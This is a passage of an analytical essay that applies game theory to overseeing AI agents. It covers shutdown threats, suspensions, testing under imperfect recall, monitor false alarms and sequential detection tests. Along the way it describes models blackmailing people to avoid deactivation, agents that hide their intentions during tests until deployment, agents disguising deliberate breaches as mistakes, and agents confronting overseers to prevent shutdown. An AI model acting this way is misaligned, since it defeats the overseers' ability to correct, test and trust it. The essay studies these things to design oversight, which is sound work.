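In one of Ismail's examples, the agreement pays each player 100. Player 2 can switch to a move that pays it 105, but player 1 would still get 100. Player 2 could also reduce player 1's payoff to 0, but only by reducing its own to 0, so that move doesn't count under optimin. Each player's worst case under optimin is therefore 100. Ordinary maximin ranks all the actions in this game equally, since each guarantees 0. The only Nash equilibrium pays each player 5.

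In *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance*, Ismail (2022) proves that for every Nash equilibrium there is an optimin in which each player guarantees itself at least its equilibrium payoff, even if others make profitable deviations. The result holds for any number of players and for both zero-sum and non-zero-sum games. In two-player zero-sum games, optimin coincides with maximin.

He illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma played 100 times, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 a round and mutual defection gives each 1. Suppose both players follow tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. A player gains by defecting in the last round, but by then the other player has already collected 297. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, both always defect and each gets 100.

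Seven takes this further in a game where a breach ends the relationship. Two players share a resource, and either can liquidate it at any time. If only one does, it gets five times as much as the other, and nobody can punish it afterwards. Under his conditions, both players liquidate immediately in every equilibrium, no matter how patient they are. But with a discount factor of 0.8, there are optimins in which they wait until a period between 19 and 24. This guarantees each player 12.41, compared with 5.44 from liquidating at once.

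In these examples, the victim of a breach still gets enough to make the agreement worthwhile. An overseer could reason the same way about the whole arrangement before deploying an agent. Ignoring discounting, five periods of compliance at 2 each would more than cover a later loss of 8. Once the agent has deviated, however, the overseer keeps its past gains whether it continues or stops, so only future payoffs should count. If it chooses Continue for the coming period, it still loses 8 from the agent's profitable breach, so its worst case is the same under optimin as under maximin.

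### Responding to the mistake that happened

The overseer could also prepare for the error it has seen and assume that the other player is otherwise playing as rationally as possible, as Ganzfried (2022) does in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*. The method requires the other player to make the observed move with at least some small probability, finds the equilibria under that constraint, and then lets that minimum shrink to zero. Trembling-hand perfection, by contrast, allows for mistakes everywhere, including ones that nobody has seen.

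His example is a simplified poker game. Each player puts in 0.50, and player 1 receives a winning or a losing hand with equal probability. Player 1 can check, bet 1, or bet 2. Player 2 does not see the hand and can call or fold. In equilibrium, player 1 never bets 1, so a bet of 1 is a mistake. Player 2 can respond by calling with any probability from 1/2 to 2/3 without giving player 1 a reason to make that bet. Trembling-hand perfection and three related refinements allow any probability in this range, whereas observable perfect equilibrium selects 5/9.

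The value 5/9 comes from the payoffs. If player 2 calls with probability c, player 1 loses 2/3 − c by betting 1 with a winning hand and 2c − 1 by betting 1 with a losing hand, compared with its best alternative. At c = 1/2, player 1 loses nothing by making this mistake with a losing hand, and at c = 2/3, it loses nothing with a winning one. At c = 5/9, it loses 1/9 with either hand, which is the most player 2 can be sure of gaining from the mistake. Player 2 is still guarding against a worst case, but it is uncertain about which hand player 1 bet with.

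An overseer might similarly look for a response that works reasonably well whether the agent broke the rules by mistake or on purpose. But Ganzfried proves only for two-player zero-sum games that such an equilibrium exists and that a computer can find it efficiently, so the overseer can borrow the idea but not these guarantees.

*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows how much can depend on positions that players would not reach if they all followed the equilibrium. Programs for games like poker often compute a rough plan in advance and refine parts of it during play. To do this safely, they solve an auxiliary game in which the opponent may choose whether or how to enter the part being refined. The auxiliary game can have many equilibria of equal value, and some include poor play at positions that the opponent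 avoids in that game but may well reach in the real one.

In their example, player 1 tries to match a hidden coin. A match scores 1, a miss scores 0, and forfeiting scores −1, so forfeiting is worse than either guess. Yet a plan that forfeits half the time is an equilibrium of one such auxiliary game, because the opponent can stay out and the plan is never used. Kubíček and colleagues address this by making the opponent enter with at least a small probability. In standard test games, this in some cases more than halved the amount a best-responding opponent could gain.

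Their results also apply only to two-player zero-sum games, but the same weakness can affect an escalation policy. If everyone expects the agent to comply, a careless response to deviations looks as good as a careful one, because no one expects to use either. The overseer should judge the response as if they will have to carry it out.

### Mixing an estimate with the worst case

An overseer that partly trusts its estimate can put some weight on the estimate and the rest on the worst case. In Ganzfried's safe equilibrium, the opponent responds rationally with probability 1 − ε and plays whatever is worst for us with probability ε. He says the opponent's irrational behaviour may be arbitrary, but his definition assumes the worst case. Unlike the tiny probabilities in trembling-hand perfection, ε can take any value from 0 to 1. Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium exists for every value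 of ε in any finite game, including non-zero-sum games and games with more than two players.

In his version of the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each loses 10 if they crash. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each swerves 90% of the time. This strategy remains sound if the driver thinks the chance of a worst-case opponent, ε, is at most 10%. Above 10%, the driver should always swerve, which is also the maximin strategy. In a second example, a defender divides its attention among three targets. It keeps its equilibrium strategy when ε is below 0.314 and uses maximin when ε is above 0.569. Between those values, its best strategy differs from both.

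Safe equilibrium always recommends Stop when applied directly to a single period of the running example, because the rational agent and the worst-case agent both deviate. The overseer instead needs to mix the worst case with its own estimate. Ganzfried describes an existing method of this kind, restricted Nash response, which assumes that the opponent follows a fixed model with some probability and otherwise plays its best response to us. Researchers developed the method for two-player zero-sum games, where that best response is also our worst case. None of this work models the shutdown of an AI agent, so we apply it here through a worked example.

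Suppose the overseer estimates that the agent deviates 5% of the time. It gives this estimate a weight of 1 − w, and gives a weight of w to the worst case, in which the agent deviates for certain. The overall chance of a deviation is then 0.05 + 0.95w. Substituting this for p gives

Continue: 1.5 − 9.5w

Restrict: 0.9 − 1.9w

Stop: 0.

Continue is better than Restrict when 0.6 exceeds 7.6w, so the overseer continues when w is below about 0.079. The overseer restricts when w is between about 0.079 and about 0.474, and stops when w is higher.

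| Weight on the worst case (w) | Overall chance of a deviation | Value of Continue | Value of Restrict | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.50 | 0.90 | Continue |
| 0.04 | 8.8% | 1.12 | 0.82 | Continue |
| 0.10 | 14.5% | 0.55 | 0.71 | Restrict |
| 0.30 | 33.5% | −1.35 | 0.33 | Restrict |
| 0.50 | 52.5% | −3.25 | −0.05 | Stop |
| 1 | 100% | −8.00 | −1.00 | Stop |

The lower threshold is much more sensitive than the upper one to the overseer's estimate of the chance of a deviation. If the estimate is 1%, the overseer should let the agent continue unrestricted until w reaches about 0.116, then restrict it until w reaches about 0.495. At 10%, the thresholds are about 0.028 and 0.444. An overseer with only a rough estimate can therefore be fairly confident about when to stop the agent, but much less confident about when to leave it unrestricted.

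Since the agent has only two possible acts, giving weight to the worst case has the same effect as raising p. Keeping w separate shows how much of the caution comes from the agent's expected behaviour and how much from distrust of the estimate. This matters more when the estimate leaves out the worst case. Suppose the worst case is the lasting damage of 80 considered earlier, and restriction would prevent it. With the same 5% estimate for ordinary deviations, the overseer should stop choosing Continue once w passes about 0.0075, roughly a tenth of the earlier threshold.

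The overseer still has to choose w. Ganzfried suggests using prior beliefs about the opponent or knowledge of the field, and allows larger values where lives are at risk. Raising w because lives are at risk could count the stakes twice, since the payoffs already include the size of the loss. If w is a probability, it should change with the evidence. If the overseer started with w = 0.02, Bayes' rule raises w after one deviation to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 0.29, and the overseer should restrict the agent. If the overseer's estimate had been 1% instead of 5%, w would rise to about 0.67, and the overseer should stop the agent.

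Instead of choosing w, an overseer can set the largest expected loss it will accept. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) calls a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff never falls more than ε below the value of the game, which is what a player can guarantee in a two-player zero-sum game. (This ε is an amount of payoff, while Ganzfried's is a probability.) Ganzfried reports that a restricted Nash response is equivalent to the best response to the model among strategies that are ε-safe for some ε.

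In the running example, the overseer can guarantee itself 0 by stopping. If it can bear a loss of 8 in a period, it can choose any of the three responses, and at p = 0.05 it continues. If it can bear a loss of 1 but not of 8, it restricts. If it can't bear any loss, it stops. A company may find it easier to agree on a maximum loss than on a probability that its model of the agent is wrong.

### What caution costs

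If the 5% estimate is right and w is 0, Continue is worth 1.5 a period. Maximin selects Stop, which loses all of that, or 15 in total when δ is 0.9. Restrict would lose 0.6 a period, or 6 in total. But a single deviation under Continue causes a loss of 8, more than five periods of the expected benefit.

Minimax regret, another worst-case rule, takes both kinds of error into account. Hargreaves Heap and Seven mention it but do not pursue it. An overseer using this rule works out how far each action would fall short of the best one in each case, then chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the agent complies, Continue is best, so Restrict falls short by 1 and Stop by 2. If the agent deviates, Stop is best, so Continue falls short by 8 and Restrict by 1. The largest shortfalls are 8 for Continue, 1 for Restrict and 2 for Stop, so the overseer would choose Restrict. An overseer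 who rejects probabilities can therefore still have a reason not to shut the agent down.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that people can do better than Nash equilibrium players by using zero-sum rules such as maximin in positive-sum games, where both sides can gain. They construct a game with three actions per player in which two maximin players receive 6.125 each, while two Nash players receive 5.75 each. When a maximin player meets a Nash player, the maximin player receives 5.75 and the Nash player 5.625. The maximin strategy is also safer, guaranteeing 5.5 compared with 2.5 for the Nash strategy. These results contrast with the traditional view that using zero-sum rules in such games harms the people who use them. Milton Friedman, for example, argued that firms that do not act as if they were maximising profit will not survive in a competitive market.

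The paper proves that small changes to the payoffs generally leave this kind of advantage intact, so such games are not rare accidents. But when each player has only two actions, mutual maximin can never be better for both players than every Nash equilibrium. Across symmetric games with three actions and ranked payoffs, neither rule does better overall. The evidence is theorems and constructed examples. Most comparisons involve two players who both use maximin, but an overseer that becomes cautious after a deviation may be the only player doing so.

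The overseer also has less to gain from caution than the players in these games. The maximin players receive 6.125, more than their guaranteed 5.5, because the game continues and neither player harms the other as much as it could. Stop gives the overseer exactly 0 whatever the agent would have done. Restrict guarantees only −1, but it gives the overseer 1 if the agent complies.

In the one-period game, an overseer loses nothing by stopping a payoff-following agent, because Stop is also the backward-induction choice. The overseer loses 1.5 a period only if the agent would have complied 95% of the time, and the deviation has called that estimate into question.

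## Stopping for good as a deterrent

So far we have judged a shutdown by what it saves the overseer after a deviation. The prospect of a shutdown can also prevent the deviation, so that no shutdown is needed. A stop-after-deviation rule ends the interaction for good once the overseer has established that the agent deviated. We assume here that the overseer detects every deviation and that there are no false alarms (reports of deviations that did not occur).

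### When the threat works

In the running example, suppose the overseer chooses Continue until the agent deviates and then chooses Stop. An agent that always complies gets 1 in every period, which is worth 1/(1 − δ). An agent that deviates gets 4 now and nothing afterwards. Complying is at least as good when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 0.75.

At δ = 0.9, compliance is worth 10 and a deviation is worth 4, so the rule deters deviation. At δ = 0.5, compliance is worth only 2, which is less than 4, so the agent deviates. The agent can't do better by waiting, because it faces the same comparison in every later period.

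Economists call this strategy grim trigger. Fudenberg and Maskin credit James Friedman with the general idea. If players would all do better under some arrangement than in an equilibrium of the one-period game, they can sustain the arrangement by threatening to return to that equilibrium for the rest of the game. The one-period outcome of the running example is Stop, so stopping for good is Friedman's threat applied to an agent.

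In the running example, cooperation fails in a known last period and therefore in every period before it, so an overseer that announces an agent's retirement date would lose the deterrent. Yang and Rinard (2023) show in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* that a threat can still work over a fixed number of rounds if the one-round game has a second equilibrium. In their two-round example, one player can gain 1 by breaking the arrangement in the first round. The other player then switches to an equilibrium that gives the violator 1 in the second round instead of 3. The threat is credible because the player carrying it out gets 1 either way.

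### How harsh the punishment has to be

An escalation policy may not need a different response for every kind of breach and every history of earlier breaches. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) shows that, when players don't randomise, any course of play that a subgame perfect equilibrium sustains is also the outcome of a "simple" one, which specifies only a path for normal play and one punishment for each player. Any breach by a player, however small, triggers that player's punishment, and the punishment restarts if the player resists it.

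An optimal penal code punishes each player with the subgame perfect equilibrium in which that player does worst. For the agent in the running example, this is an immediate Stop, which gives it a payoff of 0. If the stop-after-deviation rule fails to deter the agent, no other credible punishment will.

But when δ is comfortably above 0.75, the overseer can afford something milder. Suppose it can also suspend the agent for T periods, during which both sides get 0, and then go back to Continue. An agent that deviates once and complies after the suspension gets

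4 + δ^(T+1)/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.9, this is 10.56 with a three-period suspension, more than the 10 from complying throughout. A four-period suspension lowers it to 9.90, so four periods are enough. At δ = 0.8 the overseer needs seven periods, and the required length grows without limit as δ falls towards 0.75.

### Whether the overseer would carry it out

The stop-after-deviation rule can be subgame perfect. After a deviation, an overseer that expects the agent to deviate in every later period does best to stop, and an agent that expects to be shut down next period whatever it does has no reason to comply in the meantime. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* likewise defines the grim strategy so that even the player who deviated first keeps deviating.

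This makes the threat depend on an odd assumption. According to a review of van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), the usual punishments are rational only if the original offender would punish the other player for failing to impose them. In the running example, the overseer would have to expect the agent to punish leniency by deviating again.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players who can talk to each other would carry out such a punishment. At δ = 0.9, shutdown leaves both sides with 0, while returning to Continue and compliance would be worth 20 to the overseer and 10 to the agent. If both believed before the breach that cooperation could last, one breach gives them little reason to give it up. But an agent that expects to renegotiate has much less to fear from deviating.

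Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly worse for both players than another of its continuations. Grim trigger fails this test, as do the four-period suspension and every other punishment that the overseer could use to support full cooperation in the running example. The overseer's highest payoff in any period is 2, which it gets only when the agent complies under Continue. Any punishment that leaves the agent with less than 10 must therefore leave the overseer with less than 20, and both would rather cancel it.

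A punishment can survive renegotiation if the punisher benefits from it. In Farrell and Maskin's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. After a breach, the offender cooperates for a limited number of periods while the other player defects. The punisher gets 3 instead of 2, so has no wish to stop early, and the offender complies because refusing would restart the punishment. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), a short reply by the same two economists, reports a general theorem on cooperation when punishments are not allowed to harm both players.

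To copy this, an overseer would need a probation period that it preferred to normal operation. That is hard to imagine for most AI agents, since restricting an agent usually makes it less useful.

Researchers have not settled how seriously to take renegotiation. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls treating it satisfactorily a longstanding challenge, and Farrell and Maskin note that no threat would work if players ignored the past entirely. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof of the conditions that guarantee weak renegotiation-proofness, and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The error does not affect the argument about the running example, which needs only the definition.

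Even without any conversation, the overseer may prefer to break its promise, as in the earlier case where it put p at 0.3. If p is still below 0.125 after the deviation, the overseer will not even want to restrict the agent. An agent that breaks the rules deliberately can exploit this by making the deviation look like a mistake. If the agent expects the overseer to overlook one deviation and stop after a second, it gets 13 from deviating once and then complying, as calculated earlier, compared with 10 from complying throughout.

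### Committing in advance, and what slips cost

The overseer can make the threat credible by giving up the choice of whether to shut the agent down. It might make shutdown automatic when the log shows a violation, or hand the decision to someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's work. An agent that follows its payoffs then complies from the start, and the overseer gets 20. If the agent can instead count on one unpunished deviation, the overseer gets −8 and then 18, for a total of 10.

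The drawback of this policy is that it also permanently stops agents that deviate only by accident. The table gives the overseer's total expected payoff from such an agent at δ = 0.9.

| Slip rate | Stop for good after the first deviation | Suspend for four periods after each deviation | Overlook the first deviation, stop for good after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.7 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
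| 1% | 17.4 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 |

At a slip rate of 5%, the strict rule ends the relationship after 20 periods on average and leaves the overseer 3.2 worse off than overlooking the first deviation would. The strict rule is still better if more than about 24% of agents would exploit that leniency. A suspension also deters those agents, with a much smaller loss to the overseer, and is better than overlooking the first deviation once they make up more than about 5% of agents.

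Suspension does badly against an agent that deviates whatever the consequences. The agent regains its full permissions every fifth period, and the total loss is about 19.5, compared with a single loss of 8 under the strict rule. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether the overseer is more worried about agents that respond to the threat or agents that don't.

### Whether the threat reaches an AI agent

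The calculations so far assume that the agent foresees the shutdown and counts it as a loss. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *Hard AI Crime*, think that advanced AI agents can meet these conditions. They call such an agent a "machina economica": nobody can meaningfully blame it, but it responds to sanctions because it treats them as losses. The *AI Crime* project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law proposes to build in this responsiveness by giving agents a compliance mechanism before they act. That amounts to choosing the agent's payoffs, which an overseer of people can't do.

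*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares 11 families of criminological theory with AI incidents from May to September 2026. The three that fit best concern opportunities and guardianship, failures within organisations, and goals that cannot be reached by legitimate means. The paper takes only an analogy from deterrence theory. It presents its findings as a test of plausibility rather than causation, so the incidents do not show that deterrence would fail.

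*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* provides some direct evidence from an existing test scenario, in which AI models that face deactivation sometimes blackmail the people making the decision. The researchers told three models the chance of an audit, which they varied from 0 to 95%. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated chance rose, and the models increasingly took it into account in their written reasoning. Naming a consequence, such as layoffs in the engineering team or the deactivation of other copies of the agent, had no consistent effect. The models generally acknowledged these consequences but acted to preserve themselves anyway.

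So a stated risk of detection can change what a model does. But the consequences mentioned in the experiment fell on others, and it did not test a promise to shut down the agent if, and only if, the agent broke the rules.

In the blackmail scenario, the agent faces deactivation before it has broken any rule, and that prospect seems to provoke the breach. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that the stated threat of replacement, and the incentives it creates, best explain the models' behaviour. The running example contains the same incentive to deviate. If the overseer will stop next period whatever the agent does, complying is worth 1 and deviating is worth 4. The stop-after-deviation rule deters only if the agent also believes that complying will let it keep operating.

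The agent must also care enough about later periods. An agent that cares only about its current task has a δ close to 0, so no future shutdown will outweigh the 3 points it can gain today. But more patience can also make things worse for the overseer. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) studies a misaligned agent that can confront its overseers to remove the risk of shutdown. If the agent loses only a finite amount by confronting them, it prefers to do so whenever its discount factor is above some threshold. An agent patient enough to be deterred by shutdown may therefore also be patient enough to confront its overseers to prevent it.

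### Retraining and replacement

Few overseers want to give up an agent permanently. They keep most of the benefit if they retrain or replace it, so that response is more credible. But the agent may lose very little.

Suppose the overseer shuts down an agent that deviates and replaces it with a new one that has the same payoffs. Let r be the weight the old agent gives to what its successor achieves, from 0 if it cares only about its own operation to 1 if it doesn't mind who reaches its goals. At δ = 0.9, if the successor complies, deviating is worth 4 + 9r to the old agent and complying is worth 10, so the threat of shutdown fails once r exceeds two-thirds. At r = 1, the agent loses nothing by being replaced and gains 3 by deviating.

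The threat of retraining can deter some agents but not others. If retraining would replace the goals that led to the breach, an agent that wants those goals pursued in future has as much to lose as it would from a shutdown. An agent that only wants to finish its current task loses nothing. Once retraining has removed the dispositions behind the breach, further punishment can deter only other agents that learn of it. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* accepts that punishing an AI could have this general deterrent effect, but concludes that this benefit does not justify the drawbacks and the radical legal changes required. It favours modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, and possibly wider civil liability.

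The company that supplies the agent may be a better target for deterrence, because it outlasts every copy. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) model AI providers whose systems instruct large populations of clients. The providers are the long-run players, even if the clients change every period. They prove that if providers care enough about future payoffs, almost any outcome that gives each provider more than it could secure alone can be an approximate equilibrium. The providers in this model play against one another, not against an overseer, but the result shows that incentives can work on a provider even when no single user or agent lasts long enough to respond to them.

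### Testing an agent that the overseer cannot punish

An overseer may be able to influence an agent before giving it a real task, without threatening punishment. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) describes an overseer who doesn't know whether an agent is aligned and cannot punish it or limit its options. The overseer can only run tests and then decide whether to deploy the agent. In each test, and in the real task, the agent chooses a good or a bad action.

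If the overseer does not deploy the agent, everyone gets 0. If the overseer deploys it, the good action gives the overseer G and the bad action gives the overseer −1. An aligned agent gets the same payoffs as the overseer. A misaligned agent gets −1 from the good action and R from the bad one. This is a severe case because the misaligned agent would rather not run at all than behave well.

If the agent knew which task was real, it would behave well in every test and badly on the real task, so the tests would be worthless. The overseer therefore wipes the agent's memory after each test and makes the tests look like the real task, which game theorists call imperfect recall. Since the agent can't tell any of these tasks apart, it must choose the good action with the same probability, γ, each time.

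Suppose the overseer deploys the agent only if it passes all N tests. The misaligned agent's expected payoff is then γ^N × [R − (R + 1)γ]. If γ is 0 it never gets deployed, and if γ is 1 it gets deployed only to do what it dislikes. Its best choice is

γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With R = 1, a misaligned agent behaves well 25% of the time if it faces one test. If it faces five, it behaves well 42% of the time but passes all five only about 1.3% of the time. The tests therefore screen out most misaligned agents. Those that pass still sometimes behave well in the real task, which Chen and colleagues call the disciplining effect.

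If R is at most 1/G, the overseer can do no better than to deploy only aligned agents. If R is larger, a misaligned agent values deployment enough to behave well most of the time to get it, and the overseer can benefit from deploying it too. To do this, the overseer runs many tests and deploys any agent whose share of good actions reaches a cutoff just below R/(R + 1).

The table shows this calculation for G = 1, R = 3 and a 20% chance that the agent is misaligned. If the agent remembers its earlier tests, the overseer can still keep it unsure whether a task is real by randomising how many tests come before the real one.

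| | Overseer commits to its testing policy | Overseer decides as it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cannot remember or recognise tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Agent remembers; number of tests is random | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The figures are the most the overseer can expect. The two in the first column are limits that the overseer approaches as the number of tests grows. At 0.9, a misaligned agent behaves well 75% of the time after deployment. At 0.8, the overseer does as well as if it could identify the aligned agents and deploy only those. At 0.6, it does no better than deploying the agent untested.

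If the overseer can't commit in advance, the threat not to deploy has the same weakness as the threat to stop. If a misaligned agent behaved well enough to be worth deploying, the overseer would deploy it whatever the tests showed, so the agent would have no reason to behave well. In equilibrium, the agent behaves just well enough that the overseer gains nothing from deploying it. The problem is worse when the agent remembers earlier occasions, because it then knows that the last possible occasion must be real rather than a test, and behaves badly on it. An overseer that isn't already confident in the agent will therefore refuse to deploy it.

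In the running example, the agent is easier to discipline because it prefers complying (a payoff of 1) to not operating. Suppose there is only one real period and the overseer commits to deploying the agent only after N clean tests. If the agent complies with probability γ, its expected payoff is γ^N × (4 − 3γ). Its best choice is to comply two-thirds of the time with one test, eight-ninths of the time with two, and always with three. Testing works even at δ = 0, where grim trigger fails.

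The scheme depends on keeping the agent unsure whether it is being tested. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) warns that an agent that can recognise a simulation may hide its intentions until it is deployed. Chen and colleagues show that an overseer that can commit still screens almost perfectly when the agent gets partial clues, provided that every clue it might see in deployment also keeps appearing in tests. The overseer must also be able to simulate the task convincingly and judge the result, which is difficult for long projects and may be hardest for the most valuable ones.

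Chen and colleagues leave repeated rounds of testing and retraining to later work. They note that a misaligned agent may have less reason to behave well if it knows that failing a test could lead to the deployment of another agent with similar preferences.

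## Acting on uncertain evidence

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows whether the agent deviated. In practice, it often learns of a possible deviation from a monitor, a program, another AI model or a human reviewer that checks the agent's work and flags anything suspicious. Monitors miss some deviations and flag some compliant work, so the overseer has to judge whether the agent deviated before it can ask why.

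### What a flag is worth

Suppose 2% of agents are persistent and deviate in every period, while the other 98% always comply. The monitor flags 90% of the periods in which an agent deviates and 5% of those in which it complies. If 10,000 agents work for one period, 200 deviate and the monitor flags 180 of those. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 that comply. Only 180 of the 670 flagged agents, about 27%, are persistent.

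At p = 0.27, Continue is worth −0.69, Restrict 0.46 and Stop 0, so the overseer should restrict a flagged agent. If the overseer mistook the 90% detection rate for the chance that a flagged agent had deviated, it would shut down 490 compliant agents along with 180 persistent ones.

Companies that monitor agents on a large scale need a false-alarm rate far below 5%, which would produce 500,000 alerts from 10 million records. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI ran a monitor for five months over tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents' work. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none reached the highest severity. OpenAI also said that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but employees can report only behaviour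 they notice, and the detection rate for well-hidden deviations could be much lower.

If the monitor flags the same agent again in the next period, the case for stopping becomes strong. It flags 162 of the 180 persistent agents a second time, but only about 25 of the 490 compliant ones, so p rises to 0.87. If it does not flag the agent again, p falls to 0.04 and the overseer can go back to Continue.

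This calculation treats the two flags as independent, but an unusual task may cause the monitor to flag a compliant agent in two consecutive periods. Let c be the share of false alarms whose cause persists into the next period and triggers another flag. The chance of a second false alarm after a first is then c + 0.05(1 − c). The table assumes that the monitor still catches deviations 90% of the time, independently in each period.

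| Share of false alarms that recur (c) | Chance of a second false alarm | p after two flags | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.87 | Stop |
| 10% | 14.5% | 0.70 | Stop |
| 30% | 33.5% | 0.50 | Restrict, narrowly |
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.39 | Restrict |
| 100% | 100% | 0.25 | Restrict |

Once about 30% of false alarms recur when the same monitor runs again, two flags from it no longer justify a shutdown. The overseer can learn more from a second check that would fail for different reasons, such as a person reading the logs, than from rerunning the monitor.

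### False alarms and deterrence

False alarms also weaken the threat of shutdown, because an agent has less reason to comply if the overseer may stop it anyway. Let q be the monitor's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, and suppose the overseer stops for good after any flag. A compliant agent survives each period with probability 1 − f, so complying is worth

V = 1/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

Deviating once and then complying is worth 4 + δ(1 − q)V. Complying is at least as good when

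δ ≥ 3/(3 + q − 4f).

With perfect observation, q is 1 and f is 0, which gives the earlier threshold of 0.75. With our monitor, the agent needs a δ of at least 0.81. If the false-alarm rate were 20%, it would need 0.97. Once f reaches q/4, which is 22.5% here, no agent is patient enough for the threat to work. This is because an agent that always complies gets 1 a period for an average of 1/f periods, while one that always deviates gets 4 a period for an average of 1/q periods, and these totals are equal when f = q/4.

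Cutting the false-alarm rate by one percentage point therefore does as much for deterrence as raising the detection rate by four. Suppose the overseer uses two independent monitors and stops only if both flag the same period. The detection rate falls to 81%, but the false-alarm rate falls to 0.25%. The required δ drops from 0.81 to 0.79, so the overseer deters more agents despite the lower detection rate.

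### Punishments triggered by noise

Economists studying cartels have faced the same problem. Members of a cartel agree to limit production to keep prices high, but each is tempted to secretly produce more. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, suppose that firms can see the market price but not each other's output. The price falls when a firm overproduces, but also when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and if the market price drops below it, they all return to their competitive output for a fixed time before restricting production again.

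A firm that secretly overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium these effects balance, so no firm cheats, and weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but still start a price war when prices are low, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't. During a price war, no firm can gain by cutting its own output while the others compete. In Green and Porter's example, each normal week has a 2.5% chance of triggering a ten-week price war, which produces about one a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

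The equivalent for an overseer is to suspend the agent for T periods after each flag. The agent complies if

(δ − δ^(T+1)) × (q − 4f) ≥ 3(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.9, the suspension must last seven periods with our monitor, compared with four under perfect observation. The table shows a compliant agent's total value to the overseer under four rules that all deter deviation. Without false alarms, that value would be 20.

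| Evidence required | Response | Value of a compliant agent |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | Stop for good | 13.8 |
| One flag | Suspend for seven periods | 16.2 |
| Flags from two independent monitors | Stop for good | 19.6 |
| Flags from two independent monitors | Suspend for six periods | 19.8 |

Better evidence helps more here than a milder response. Pearce (1992), quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that to deter as well as a severe punishment, a mild one has to be triggered more often, by evidence that is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. In the running example, a permanent stop deters at δ = 0.9 as long as q − 4f is at least 0.33, whereas a seven-period suspension needs at least 0.64. An overseer with the harsher penalty can therefore wait for evidence that misses most deviations but almost never implicates a compliant agent. This reasoning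 applies only to agents that respond to the threat, because a persistent agent would keep causing losses until the evidence arrived.

Punishing agents on noisy evidence also makes the overseer's commitment problem worse, because even when the threat of suspension deters violations, the overseer has to keep suspending agents it believes are innocent.

### Tests for continuous monitoring

An overseer usually checks its evidence repeatedly, and each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that standard statistical tests, which assume a fixed sample size, lose their guarantees if the user can stop at any time. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect in tests that monitor AI evaluation systems for changes over time. A common rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A test designed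 for continuous checking raised false alarms on 3%, while detecting at least 83% of each type of real change.

Tests of this sort work like a series of bets against the claim that the agent is complying. The overseer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets it each period at odds that are fair if the claim is true. Its wealth is then not expected to grow if the agent is complying, so a large gain is evidence against the claim. By Ville's inequality, if the agent is complying, the chance that the overseer's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the overseer watches.

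With our monitor, each flag multiplies the wealth by 0.9/0.05, or 18, and each period without a flag multiplies it by 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105. For a compliant agent, the average multiplier is exactly 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the agent is persistent are the prior odds times the wealth. With a 2% prior, p reaches 0.125 when the wealth is 7 and 0.5 when it is 49. If the overseer restricts at 7 and stops at 49, at most one compliant agent in 7 will ever be restricted and at most one in 49 will ever be shut down. Stopping at the first flag would eventually shut down every compliant agent.

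The guarantee depends on the assumed false-alarm rate being correct. If the monitor actually flagged 10% of compliant periods, the expected wealth against a compliant agent would nearly double each period, and the bound would fail. The test is also slow to catch an agent that starts deviating late. After 20 periods without a flag, the wealth is so small that it would take 17 flags in a row to bring it back to 49. The overseer can restart the test at intervals, but each restart adds to the risk of a false alarm.

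Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, develop such tests for games. One checks whether play is consistent with some Nash equilibrium, which the observer need not know. For each player and each possible action, the observer calculates X, the payoff the player received minus the payoff it would have received from that action. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The observer multiplies the wealth for that player-action pair by 1 − λX, where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. The wealth tends to grow if the player keeps passing up a better action. With m pairs, the observer raises an alarm when the wealth for any pair reaches m/α, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below α.

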